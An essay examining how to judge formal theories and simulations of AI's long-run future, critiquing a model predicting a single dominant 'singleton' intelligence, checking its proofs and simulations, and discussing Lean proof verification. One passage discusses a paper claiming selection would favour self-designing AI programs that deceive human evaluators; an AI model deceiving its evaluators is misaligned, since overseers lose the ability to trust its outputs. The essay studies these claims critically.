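# Evidence standards for formal theories and simulations of long-run AI outcomes

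## What a formal theory of AI's distant future claims, and what can support it

A formal theory is a set of definitions and assumptions exact enough to prove consequences from. Since at least the 1980s, computer scientists, economists and philosophers have built such theories about the long-run future of artificial intelligence. Some describe how fast AI capability would grow if AI systems took over designing their successors. Others concern whether capable agents will tend to seek power, or whether one agent must come to dominate the rest. These events are too far ahead for anyone to observe, so support for the theories usually comes from a proof, a computer simulation or both.

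The blog post *Godlike Causal Eventuality* illustrates most of the difficulties with formal theories of AI's distant future. Nathan Langley, a physics undergraduate at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro who does research independently, published it in May 2026. Langley imagines a universe with a thousand competing intelligences, biological or artificial, all learning and growing, and concludes that "one always wins". He calls the winner a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2005 for a world with a single decision-making agent at the top. Langley uses it more narrowly, for an agent whose capability, divided by that of any rival, grows without limit.

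The post also contains a disclaimer. Langley describes the results as numerical and the derivations as proof sketches, and adds that none of the work has gone through peer review. Langley is confident in the simulations and less so in the cosmological part, which applies the model to the question of why astronomers see no alien civilisations. A reader could take all this for modesty and move on. But the admissions concern different things, and it pays to keep four questions apart:

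- Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions?
- Does the computer code solve the equations?
- Does the model describe real AI systems?
- Does the description still hold far in the future?

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. A correct proof can be about a world unlike ours, and a program without bugs can accurately solve the wrong equations. The disclaimer doesn't cover the question about real AI systems. Langley addresses it only near the end of the post, conceding that the model has no spatial structure and leaves out texture that real systems have.

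### Terms for different kinds of support

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A theorem is a statement with a complete proof from stated assumptions, such as Euclid's result that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A proof sketch is an outline that leaves steps to fill in, any of which may fail. Langley's post gives a one-sentence sketch in which a slight initial advantage brings an agent more resources, which bring faster growth, which takes the agent over a threshold first, after which it leaves the others behind. Each of these steps needs its own argument. A conjecture is a precise statement that its proposer believes but has not proved. Despite its name, Fermat's Last Theorem was a conjecture until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

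Simulations yield numerical results, which are outputs computed for particular parameter values, starting points and random draws. Langley ran 200 trials with ten agents in each, and the agent that started ahead won every time. Concluding that the agent that starts ahead always wins would require either a theorem or some reason to think that the untried cases resemble the tried ones.

Engineers distinguish two ways of checking a simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as finding out how closely a model meets its own specifications, and validation as finding out how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Suppose a program computes the Earth's path around the Sun from Newton's laws and ignores the other planets. Verifying it means checking that it returns the ellipse that the mathematics gives. Validating it means comparing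 that ellipse with the Earth's observed positions and deciding whether the discrepancy matters for the intended use. It may matter for a space probe but will not for a calendar.

Langley did some verification, showing that the computed solutions of the growth equation match the exact ones with an error of 0.000 per cent. Validation is much harder to obtain. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's outputs agree with data or accepted theory. Extrapolation means applying a relation outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Nobody has observed rival agents racing past Langley's threshold, and Langley says everything interesting in the model happens around it.

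The model is also a toy model, meaning that it is deliberately simplified to keep a few mechanisms and drop the rest. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) discusses Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two colours start at random places on a grid and move when fewer than about 30 per cent of their neighbours share their colour. Sharply separated neighbourhoods appear after a few steps, although no agent is programmed to seek them. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but it doesn't establish that they did so in Chicago, because the model leaves out income, education and many other factors.

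Reutlinger and colleagues call this how-possibly understanding. They contrast it with how-actually understanding, which a toy model can give when it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, as the one-planet orbit belongs to Newtonian mechanics. There is no well-confirmed theory of competing superintelligences for Langley's model to belong to. The model uses the competitive version of the Lotka–Volterra equations from population ecology, and the predator–prey version is among Reutlinger and colleagues' standard examples of a free-standing toy model. On its own, Langley's model can be expected to show how a singleton might arise, but the claim that one always does needs further support.

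### The growth equation

The centre of the model is an equation for how fast capability grows. Langley credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here S is an agent's capability, t is time and dS/dt is the rate at which S rises. The growth exponent β sets how much an agent's current capability helps it gain more. If β = 1, current capability doesn't help, and S rises in a straight line. If β = 0, dS/dt is proportional to S, and S rises exponentially, as with compound interest. If β is negative, doubling S more than doubles dS/dt.

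The equation has an exact solution. By the chain rule, S^β changes at the rate β·S^(β−1)·S^(1−β), which simplifies to the constant β. Starting from S = 1, S^β therefore equals 1 + βt, so S = (1 + βt)^(1/β) for any β other than zero. If β is negative, 1 + βt falls steadily and reaches zero at t = −1/β. This proves that, under the equation, S becomes infinite at that time.

| Time | S with β = 0.5 | S with β = 0 | S with β = −0.3 |
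|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | about 2,150 |
| 3.3 | 7.02 | 27.1 | about 4.6 million |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value (infinite at t = 3.33) |

At t = 1 the three columns are still close together. By t = 3.3 they have nothing in common.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies a more general form of the same equation. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers typically assume that the equation will stop matching reality before the critical date, perhaps because capability reaches a ceiling. On that reading, the critical date is a rough estimate of when factors outside the model must start to determine what happens.

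### The set-up and its assumptions

Langley makes β fall from positive to negative along a smooth S-shaped curve as an agent's capability passes a threshold, T. An agent below T gets diminishing returns from improving itself, while one above T is on course for the runaway growth in the right-hand column.

A second rule divides up resources. Agent i receives the share

R_i / R_max = S_i^α / Σ S_j^α

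where R_max is the total available, the sum runs over all the agents, and α sets how strongly capability attracts resources. Take two agents with capabilities 10 and 1. If α = 0 each gets half. If α = 1 the stronger gets 91 per cent, and if α = 2 it gets 99 per cent. Langley bases the rule on Steve Omohundro's argument of 2008 that a capable agent will seek resources because they serve almost any goal. Resources speed up growth in turn, so an advantage feeds on itself. Ecologists call the outcome competitive exclusion: when two populations live off the same supply, even a tiny difference in growth rate lets one of them crowd out the other eventually.

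However, exclusion by itself is slow. Langley compared two runs with the same starting conditions. At t = 6.8, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as its rival in the run with no threshold, and about 19 million times as capable in the run where it could cross a threshold into β = −0.3.

Langley's later preprint, *Singleton Attractors*, lists the assumptions as A1 to A5 and offers proofs, some of them incomplete. The blog post already shows that the argument needs a law of growth, a rule for sharing resources, agents that start out unequal and do not merge, and a threshold that some agent can reach. A4, the assumption about the threshold, states that β is negative above some level of capability and that agents can reach that level.

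### Putting the "if" back

According to the post, a single dominant agent is inevitable in any environment where agents can recursively improve themselves. Langley still summarises the preprint in a similar way, saying it shows why one dominant intelligence is "the inevitable long-run outcome". A reader should first restore the assumptions that such sentences omit. If capability obeys the growth equation, resources flow to the more capable, β turns negative above some threshold, and agents can reach that threshold, then one agent will outgrow every rival without limit.

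The rewritten version shows that the headline's condition is much weaker than the condition in the mathematics, which also includes A4. The headline requires only that agents be able to improve themselves recursively. An agent with β = 0.5 meets that requirement, because each gain helps it make the next and it keeps improving forever, but it never explodes.

The next step is to find the decisive premise, the assumption without which the conclusion no longer follows. Economists have a similar idea, the critical assumption. Dani Rodrik, quoted in an article from the Cato Institute, defines it as an assumption that would substantively change the model's conclusion if replaced by something arguably more realistic. For example, if employers have to take the going wage as given, the standard model predicts that a minimum wage reduces employment. If employers are powerful enough to influence wages,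 another model predicts that it raises employment. Both derivations are sound, so which prediction applies depends on whether employers have that power.

The same test can be run on Langley's model. Suppose two agents have separate and equal resources, so that only the growth equation matters, and one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1. With β = 0.5, the leader's 10 per cent advantage shrinks to 1.6 per cent by t = 10 and keeps shrinking. With β = 0, it stays at 10 per cent. With β = −0.3, the leader becomes infinite at t = 3.24, when its rival is at about 147,000. Only the negative exponent increases the leader's relative advantage. Competition for shared resources can also widen a gap without any threshold, but the claim covers every environment, including those where agents do not draw on the same supply, so A4 is the decisive premise.

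This assumption is also nearly the conclusion. If whoever crosses a certain threshold then grows to infinity, it follows almost immediately that the first to cross gets infinitely far ahead. Langley acknowledges this in the preprint, calling the structure "close to tautological".

In the two-agent example, the rival reaches every level of capability the leader does, only 0.09 time units later. If both hit the same ceiling, as Ord's remarks about infinity suggest they might, the leader would have a short head start rather than an unlimited capability ratio over the rival, and the outcome would depend on what the leader managed to do in that time.

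### Is the decisive premise true?

There is a respectable argument that Langley's β could be negative. Ord starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology A improves at the rate δ·L^λ·A^(1−β). L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and Jones's β, which is positive, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If L is constant, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they run, the same computers supply more AI labour as A rises. L then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. This exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which corresponds to a negative β in Langley's notation, where a single exponent covers all these effects.

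The opposing view is that most problems have exponentially large spaces of possible solutions, so each further gain takes exponentially more work and self-improvement soon slows to a stop. Yudkowsky describes this view but rejects it, partly because human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each advance in intelligence. More recently, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, lists diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and the growing resources needed to check each new system as possible limits on long-run growth. On this account, AI could improve over a few generations without sustained acceleration.

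Measurement may not settle the dispute soon. Starting from S = 1, an agent with β = 0.01 has a capability of 132 at t = 5, and an agent with β = −0.01 has 169. Even after this hundredfold growth, the two would be hard to tell apart with the rough yardsticks available for AI capability. Yet only the agent with β = −0.01 ever reaches infinite capability, at t = 100. If the form of the equation is in doubt as well as the value of β, Ord argues in the conclusion of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, although they still count as weak evidence.

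Yudkowsky contrasts this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942. That reaction also had a threshold, since the pile of uranium and graphite would sustain it only once each neutron led, on average, to more than one new neutron. The physicist Enrico Fermi understood neutrons and uranium, so he could calculate beforehand that the pile would cross the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody understands machine intelligence well enough to make that sort of calculation for T.

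### Uses of a conditional theorem

A theorem that assumes A4 can be useful even though A4 is very uncertain and much depends on it. The theorem doesn't make A4 more probable, but it helps clarify what people disagree about. Yudkowsky argues that the more formal a theory is, the more easily people can agree on what it predicts while still disputing whether it is true. In his view, the main benefit is getting a theory's hidden workings on paper, where others can inspect them. With the theorem, two people who disagree about whether a single AI must come to dominate can ask whether returns to self-improvement ever rise with capability, and whether any system will become capable enough for that to happen. Someone who expects many AI systems to coexist indefinitely has to reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and should be able to say which.

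Conditional theorems can also reveal requirements that nobody had noticed. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI system has to design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, when capability rises in such steps, it can become infinite by a finite date only if the gains add up to infinity over endless generations and the generation times add up to a finite total. A scenario from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Running twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

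If the generation time has any minimum, even a single day, the infinity disappears, however large the gain at each step. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and a leader can still pull away from its rivals for as long as the process continues, so a singleton in Langley's sense remains possible. But no agent could follow the equation with a negative β all the way to infinity. Anyone defending A4 as written has to explain how the time needed to build and test a new AI system could shrink towards zero.

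## Checking a proof, a proof sketch and a conjecture

To check a proof, a reader first lists its hypotheses, the conditions the theorem needs, including any that the author states once and never mentions again. The reader then checks that each step follows from the ones before it, and looks for cases the argument omits, such as ties, values of zero and quantities that never converge. Finally, the reader checks whether the hypotheses hold in the situation the author cares about. One theorem in Langley's preprint, *Singleton Attractors*, fails only the last of these checks.

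### A race between two agents

Theorem 3.4 of the preprint, on finite-time separation, concerns a leader that is above the threshold T and a follower that stays below it. It states that if β is negative above T, the ratio of their capabilities becomes infinite at some finite time.

The proof depends on a change of variable. Let r be the leader's share of the resources, with the total set to 1. Above T, the leader's capability S grows at the rate r·S^(1+|β|), where |β| is the size of β without its minus sign. Following S all the way to infinity is awkward, so the proof follows u = S^(−|β|) instead, the same power of S that gave the exact solution of the growth equation. It reaches zero exactly when S becomes infinite, and with shared resources it changes at the rate

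−|β|·r

The leader always holds at least half of the resources, so u falls at a rate of at least |β|/2 and must reach zero. The follower is still below T at that moment, so the ratio is infinite.

These steps are sound. But does the follower really stay below T? The preprint's default settings provide a test. They put α at 1, T at 3, and β at 0.5 below T and −0.3 above it, and they start the agents at 1.1 and 1.0. If β switches suddenly at T, instead of along Langley's smooth curve, the run can be worked out by hand:

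| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | start |
| 2.57 | 3 | 2.57 | 1.17 | leader crosses T |
| 3.19 | 5.15 | 3 | 1.72 | follower crosses T |
| 4.73 | 100 | 5.00 | 20 | |
| 5.58 | infinite | 5.08 | infinite | leader diverges |

The follower crosses T about 0.6 time units after the leader. The leader takes 3.0 units to get from T to infinity with its actual share of the resources, and would need 3^(−0.3)/0.3, or 2.4 units, even with all of them. For most of that time the follower is above T, where the theorem doesn't apply, so the printed proof doesn't cover the model's default run. It would cover a more uneven race. If the follower started at 1, the leader would have to start at about 1.21 or higher for the follower to stay below T until the end.

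The table also shows that the conclusion survives, since the ratio does become infinite. A different argument proves it. Write L for the leader's capability and F for the follower's. With α = 1, and with both agents above T, the two growth equations are

dL/dt = L^2.3 / (L + F) and dF/dt = F^2.3 / (L + F)

Dividing one by the other removes both the shared denominator and time, leaving dL/dF = (L/F)^2.3. Integrating this shows that F^(−1.3) − L^(−1.3) keeps a constant value, c, for the rest of the run. Because L is larger than F, c is positive. In the default run it is 0.121. Rearranging gives an equation for the ratio:

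L/F = (1 − c·F^1.3)^(−1/1.3)

As F rises towards 5.08, c·F^1.3 approaches 1 and the ratio goes to infinity, so the follower can never pass 5.08. The leader must diverge within 4.8 time units of crossing T, because u starts at 0.72 and falls by at least 0.15 per unit. The leader therefore becomes infinite while the follower is still finite, whether the follower is above or below T. If β follows a smooth curve, an integral replaces the powers, but the denominators cancel in the same way.

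The repair changes the explanation of why the leader wins, as well as the proof. In the default run, the rival reaches the explosive regime and still loses, like the rival with separate resources in the earlier example. Langley's theorem suggests instead that the leader wins because its rival hasn't yet reached that regime.

### From two agents to a crowd

Langley offers the many-agent version only as a conjecture. The printed proof cannot cover it, because that would require every rival to stay below T while the leader diverges. When ten agents start close together, several may cross T in quick succession, as the follower did above.

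The division trick works for any number of agents. Under Langley's rule for sharing resources, every agent's growth equation has the same denominator, the sum over all agents, so it cancels when one equation is divided by another. If all agents follow the same growth equation, with the same β and T, and one starts ahead of all the others, then each follower's capability stays within a finite bound until the leader's diverges. This settles the simplest form of the conjecture. The argument fails with random shocks because they affect each agent separately, and Langley covers them in a separate theorem.

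The argument also fails if the agents have different thresholds. If the follower's threshold in the default run is lowered to about 2.26 while the leader's stays at 3, the follower gets its burst of growth early, draws level with the leader exactly as both reach 3, and stays level all the way to infinity. The ratio ends at 1 and there is no singleton. If the follower's threshold is slightly lower than that, the follower wins. A claim about any environment in which agents improve themselves has to cover agents with different thresholds, because nobody has given a reason why rival AI systems, let alone rival civilisations, would share one.

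The evidence for the conjecture is the 200 ten-agent runs in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, all of which the initial leader won. If one starting position in a hundred produced a different winner, 200 random runs would still miss every such position 13 per cent of the time. If one in ten thousand did, they would miss every one 98 per cent of the time. A program that draws its thresholds at random also has essentially no chance of landing on the exact tie at 2.26.

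If the ten agents shared one growth equation, algebra already guarantees the result of all 200 runs, so neither these runs nor more like them can settle the question for agents whose equations differ. Algebra also guarantees the post's finding that agents drop out strictly in order from the weakest up, since agents with the same equation can't overtake one another.

### A theory with its hypotheses on show

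Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a similar future with much more attention to what the proofs need. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. A self-designing program may produce a successor quite unlike itself, whereas biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an infinite tree, in which a line of descent never returns to an earlier program.

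The central quantity is the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program n and let Z_n(s) be the total size of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is the limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows, which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. If a lineage's fitness alternates between 1 and 4, it multiplies by 4 every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A rival lineage with a steady fitness of 2.1 has a lower average fitness (2.1 against 2.5), but after 100 generations it is about 130 times as large. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do, and the program's own fitness can be a poor guide to that.

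The limit does not always exist. In Harris's example, fitness stays at 1 for a while, then at 2 for far longer, then at 1 for far longer again, and so on, so the running average never settles. The theory defines an upper and a lower exponent for such lineages, and the later theorems specify which one they use.

Fitness need not rise in this model. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one again, and so on down to zero. The main theorem rules this out by assuming that reachable fitness has a finite ceiling, f*, and that every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can only make further copies. Harris calls the second assumption η-locking. Under these assumptions, the population's mean fitness converges to f*.

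To illustrate the proof, suppose f* is 2 and η is 0.1, and call the locked copies with fitness above 1.9 the locked group. The rest of the population cannot multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less have at most 1.9 offspring each, and an unlocked program above 1.9 loses at least a tenth of its offspring to the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest. At least one line in the locked group multiplies by more than 1.9 per generation, because some reachable program has fitness above 1.9 and leaves locked copies. The locked group therefore takes over the population. The same argument works with 1.99 or 1.999 in place of 1.9, so mean fitness must approach 2.

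Harris then removes the ceiling on fitness. A newly designed program may now be so fit that it swamps every locked copy made before it, and most of its own offspring may be useless. Harris constructs a population in which programs of zero fitness keep reappearing as a large fraction of the total. Mean fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values at some times, but Harris lists as an open question whether it can also keep falling back to low ones.

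Even here, the abstract goes further than the mathematics. It states that evolution will select for deception if deceiving human evaluators raises fitness beyond what genuine usefulness earns. The proposition behind this also assumes, as Harris states openly in the body of the paper, that programs can approach maximum usefulness and maximum deception at the same time. If programs instead divide their effort between the two, and usefulness earns twice as much fitness per unit of effort, deception still adds to fitness. But the fittest program puts all its effort into being useful, so selection drives deception out.

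The main theorem's hypotheses are also not very realistic as a forecast. Harris's programs don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or adjust their designs to what other programs are doing. Locking makes more sense as a rule that developers might impose than as something AI systems would do unprompted. It also has an odd consequence for a theory of self-designing AI. Harris proves that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly every program ends up unable to design anything new.

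### What a proof checker certifies

Harris used ChatGPT to help with the proofs and reports having verified all of its suggestions. A proof checker can do much of this verification. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

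The guarantee has conditions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, notes that a user can add new axioms to Lean, including false ones, or skip a proof with the command "sorry". Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a complete proof should use only the three standard ones. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept a false result.

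Getting the statement right is a more common difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers: if n is 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Xena gives a short definition in Lean that looks just like it and compiles without errors. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any purported proof of it, but can't check whether the statement is the one the author meant. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

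A checked proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes finding some Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem from translating a written argument faithfully, step by step. People tend to confuse these two tasks. An AI system that only has to find some proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper's main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. It shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the reasoning in the written argument still needs to check it.

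Lean would accept Langley's Theorem 3.4 because it is correct as stated: if the follower stays below T, the ratio becomes infinite. Formal checking would not test whether the default run satisfies that hypothesis. An attempt to prove the theorem without the hypothesis would fail where the follower crosses T, and the author would have to restrict the theorem or find a better argument.

### Errors in the longest proof

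In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a far larger exercise, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's guide to the proof by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the kernel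 checked every logical step.

The theorem held up, but the published proof had errors. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way. Langley's two-agent result is a smaller example of the same problem, since its conclusion is true but the printed argument doesn't prove it.

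Expert readers had missed that error for forty years, in a proof that many other results depended on. Simpler arguments don't always get closer scrutiny either. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, a standard part of economics courses, says roughly that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree. In 2026 Axiom's system flagged an assumption in it that Aumann had stated but never proved, according to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). Scott Kominers of Harvard had taught the theorem dozens of times. If gaps like these can survive in heavily used mathematics, the lack of complaints about an AI preprint that few people have read is weak evidence that it is correct.

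The classification also shows that humans still have to check definitions. The final statement rests on about 5,600 lines of them, and as of November 2026, according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups. The post gives the fact that Axiom's proof goes through as the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false and so could not be proved. Mathematicians can also test definitions in other ways. Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) builds 15 of the sporadic groups from other mathematical objects and proves how many elements each one has. Comparing these numbers with the expected sizes, such as 7,920 for the smallest group, would probably reveal a faulty construction.

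A theory of AI's future has much less protection of this kind. If Langley's S is a poor definition of capability, no known total comes out wrong and the proof still holds, because the theorem is about S, whatever S is. Similarly, a Lean proof that agents tend to seek power would be about whatever quantity the code defines as power.

### The excuse for an unfinished sketch

Until recently, an author with a plausible proof sketch had a good reason not to formalise it in Lean. Written proofs skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier work, whereas a Lean proof must include every step and start from the small part of mathematics already formalised. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, from Anthropic, says people expected that project to take years. Anthropic has since produced the proof, in 13 million lines of AI-written code. Smaller projects can be cheap. In one, Vasily Ilin, who also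 worked on the classification, designed the proof strategy and audited the critical definitions, while AI agents did the proving. Ilin says the AI models cost about $6,300.

Theorem 3.4 is much smaller by comparison. It needs first-year calculus, and the repaired version needs one more integration. For results of this size, the work involved is no longer much of an excuse for leaving out steps. An author who can't finish a proof can at least write the exact statement in Lean and put a "sorry" at each missing step, so that readers can see how many gaps there are and what must be proved to fill each one.

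Some sketches are unfinished because there isn't yet an exact statement to prove. Langley's argument about why astronomers see no alien civilisations is one example. It depends on how far civilisations spread and what astronomers could detect, and the growth model defines neither. More computing power won't help until somebody defines them. But when the statement is exact and the mathematics is elementary, a gap that remains after a serious attempt with current tools should lower a reader's confidence, because the missing step may be false or may need an unstated hypothesis.

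## Checking a simulation

Langley's claim about random shocks began as a simulation result without a proof. In *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, two agents race while random shocks raise and lower their capabilities, and one agent starts 10 per cent ahead. Langley ran the race 300 times at each of several noise levels, σ, which set the size of the shocks. The initial leader won every run at σ = 0.001 and 47 per cent of runs at σ = 1, about what a coin toss would give. At every noise level, though, one of the agents became a singleton in every run. Langley concluded that noise affects which agent wins but not whether one does.

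The later preprint, *Singleton Attractors*, retracts the earlier claim, which Langley traced to a cap in the program at S = 10^8. Its Theorem 7.1 gives a probability of runaway growth that is strictly between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as σ rises.

Even without the theorem, a reader could have found reasons to doubt the simulation. The checks below cover the program's arithmetic, its hidden limits, its rule for counting a singleton and the number of runs.

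### Exact solutions and smaller steps

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a growth equation numerically, approximates the curve in short steps of time. At each step, it calculates the current rate of growth and assumes that the rate stays the same until the next step. For example, with β = −1 the growth equation is dS/dt = S². If S starts at 1, the exact solution is S = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With a step of 0.1, Euler's method goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.221, and reaches only 6.13 at t = 1. No error message appears, and a graph of the output looks like ordinary fast growth.

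| Step | S at t = 0.5 | Error at t = 0.5 | S at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.800 | 0.200 | 6.13 |
| 0.01 | 1.973 | 0.027 | 30.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.997 | 0.0028 | 193 |
| Exact | 2 | 0 | infinite |

As the step shrinks, the output converges at t = 0.5 but keeps growing at t = 1, which suggests that the true solution may not be finite there. A single run with a step of 0.1 would not show this.

In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, the engineer Christopher Roy ranks four tests of a program from least to most demanding. The first is an expert's opinion that the output looks right. The second measures the error against a known solution, the third checks that the error shrinks as the step gets smaller, and the fourth checks that it shrinks at the expected rate. Euler's method is first-order, meaning that a step ten times smaller should leave about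 a tenth of the error. In the table, the error at t = 0.5 falls by a factor of 7.5 and then by 9.6, approaching the expected factor of ten.

The strictest test catches mistakes that the others can miss. Suppose a typo makes the exponent 1.99 instead of 2. With a step of 0.1, the typo is hard to notice because the error is already about 0.2. As the step shrinks, the output approaches 1.994, so the error levels off at 0.006 instead of falling to zero.

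Langley's error of 0.000 per cent for the growth equation is evidence of the second kind in Roy's ranking. It is good evidence that this part of the program works, but the noise runs also depend on the code for applying shocks, sharing resources and deciding who has won. NASA rates verification from 0 to 4, and any rating above 1 requires testing all the model's components and the links between them.

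Exact solutions are scarce once agents interact. To get around this, Roy recommends the method of manufactured solutions, which he credits to Roache and Steinberg. The tester picks a function, say S = 2 + sin t, and adds a term to the equation that makes this function an exact solution. For dS/dt = S², the extra term is cos t − (2 + sin t)². The function doesn't have to be a realistic path for AI capability, because the test checks only whether the program solves the equation it has been given.

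The two-agent race without noise is easier to check, because F^(−1.3) − L^(−1.3) stays constant once both agents are above T. In the default run, the constant is 0.121. If the computed value drifts, the step is too large or the code has a bug.

Noise makes the time step harder to check, because a second run with new shocks would differ anyway. The tester should use the same shocks in both runs, adding together each pair from the finer run to make one shock for the coarser run. If the simulation produces a singleton with one step but not with half that step, the larger step is too large to trust.

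A better choice of variable sometimes helps more than a smaller step. If u = 1/S, then dS/dt = S² becomes du/dt = −1. Euler's method with the same step of 0.1 now brings u to zero at t = 1, exactly when S should become infinite.

### The probability behind Theorem 7.1

The noisy version of the growth equation can be solved in much the same way. For an agent with a negative β and a share r of the resources, it is

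dS = r·S^(1+|β|) dt + σ·S dW

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The shocks are proportional to S, so a strong agent and a weak one face the same percentage swings.

With shocks but no growth, capability is the starting value S₀ multiplied by a noise factor, N = exp(σW − σ²t/2). The second term in the exponent makes a typical agent's capability shrink over time. For example, an agent that gains 50 per cent and then loses 50 per cent ends up with 75 per cent of what it had. The average across many agents stays at S₀ because a lucky few grow enormously.

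Now restore growth and write S = N·Y. The random term cancels, which leaves an ordinary equation for Y:

dY/dt = r·N^|β|·Y^(1+|β|)

If r stays fixed, the solution is

Y^(−|β|) = S₀^(−|β|) − |β|·r·∫N^|β| dt

Y becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero. The agent therefore explodes if the integral of N^|β| over all future time is larger than

c = S₀^(−|β|) / (|β|·r)

If the integral is smaller than c, the drag wins and capability sinks towards zero.

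The drag makes the integral finite. Daniel Dufresne derived its distribution in a 1990 paper on the value of payments that continue forever. By Dufresne's identity, the integral has the same distribution as 2/(β²σ²G), where G has a gamma distribution with shape 1/|β|. The probability of explosion is then the probability that G is less than 2/(β²σ²c).

The minus sign in the exponent of S₀ is easy to lose. A stronger start should make explosion more likely, so a higher S₀ has to lower c, which requires a negative exponent. For an agent that starts at 3 with β = −0.3, σ = 1 and all the resources, dropping the minus sign would change the probability of explosion from 0.99 to 0.81.

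The leader of a two-agent race holds somewhere between half of the resources and all of them. Starting from 3 with β = −0.3, the formula gives these probabilities of explosion:

| σ | With half the resources | With all the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.055 |

At σ = 0.234, the formula agrees with Langley's runs. At σ = 1, it implies that an agent with half the resources would fail to explode in about 62 of 300 runs and an agent with all the resources would fail in two or three, but the simulation reported no failures.

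### The cap, and other places to look

Langley attributes this to the cap on capability. Programmers have good reasons to add one, since a capability growing towards infinity soon exceeds the largest number a computer can store. But a capped program can't show a ratio growing without limit, so it has to count something finite instead. NASA requires modellers to record a model's limits. When results violate them, the report must include an explicit warning and at least a rough estimate of the effect.

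The cap probably isn't the whole explanation, though. According to the formula, an agent that has reached 10^8 at σ = 1 is almost certain to explode, even with only half the resources, so any run that hit the cap was probably a real success. It is still unclear what happened to the runs that should have sunk far below the cap. The program may have counted them as singletons under some looser rule, or they may not have sunk at all.

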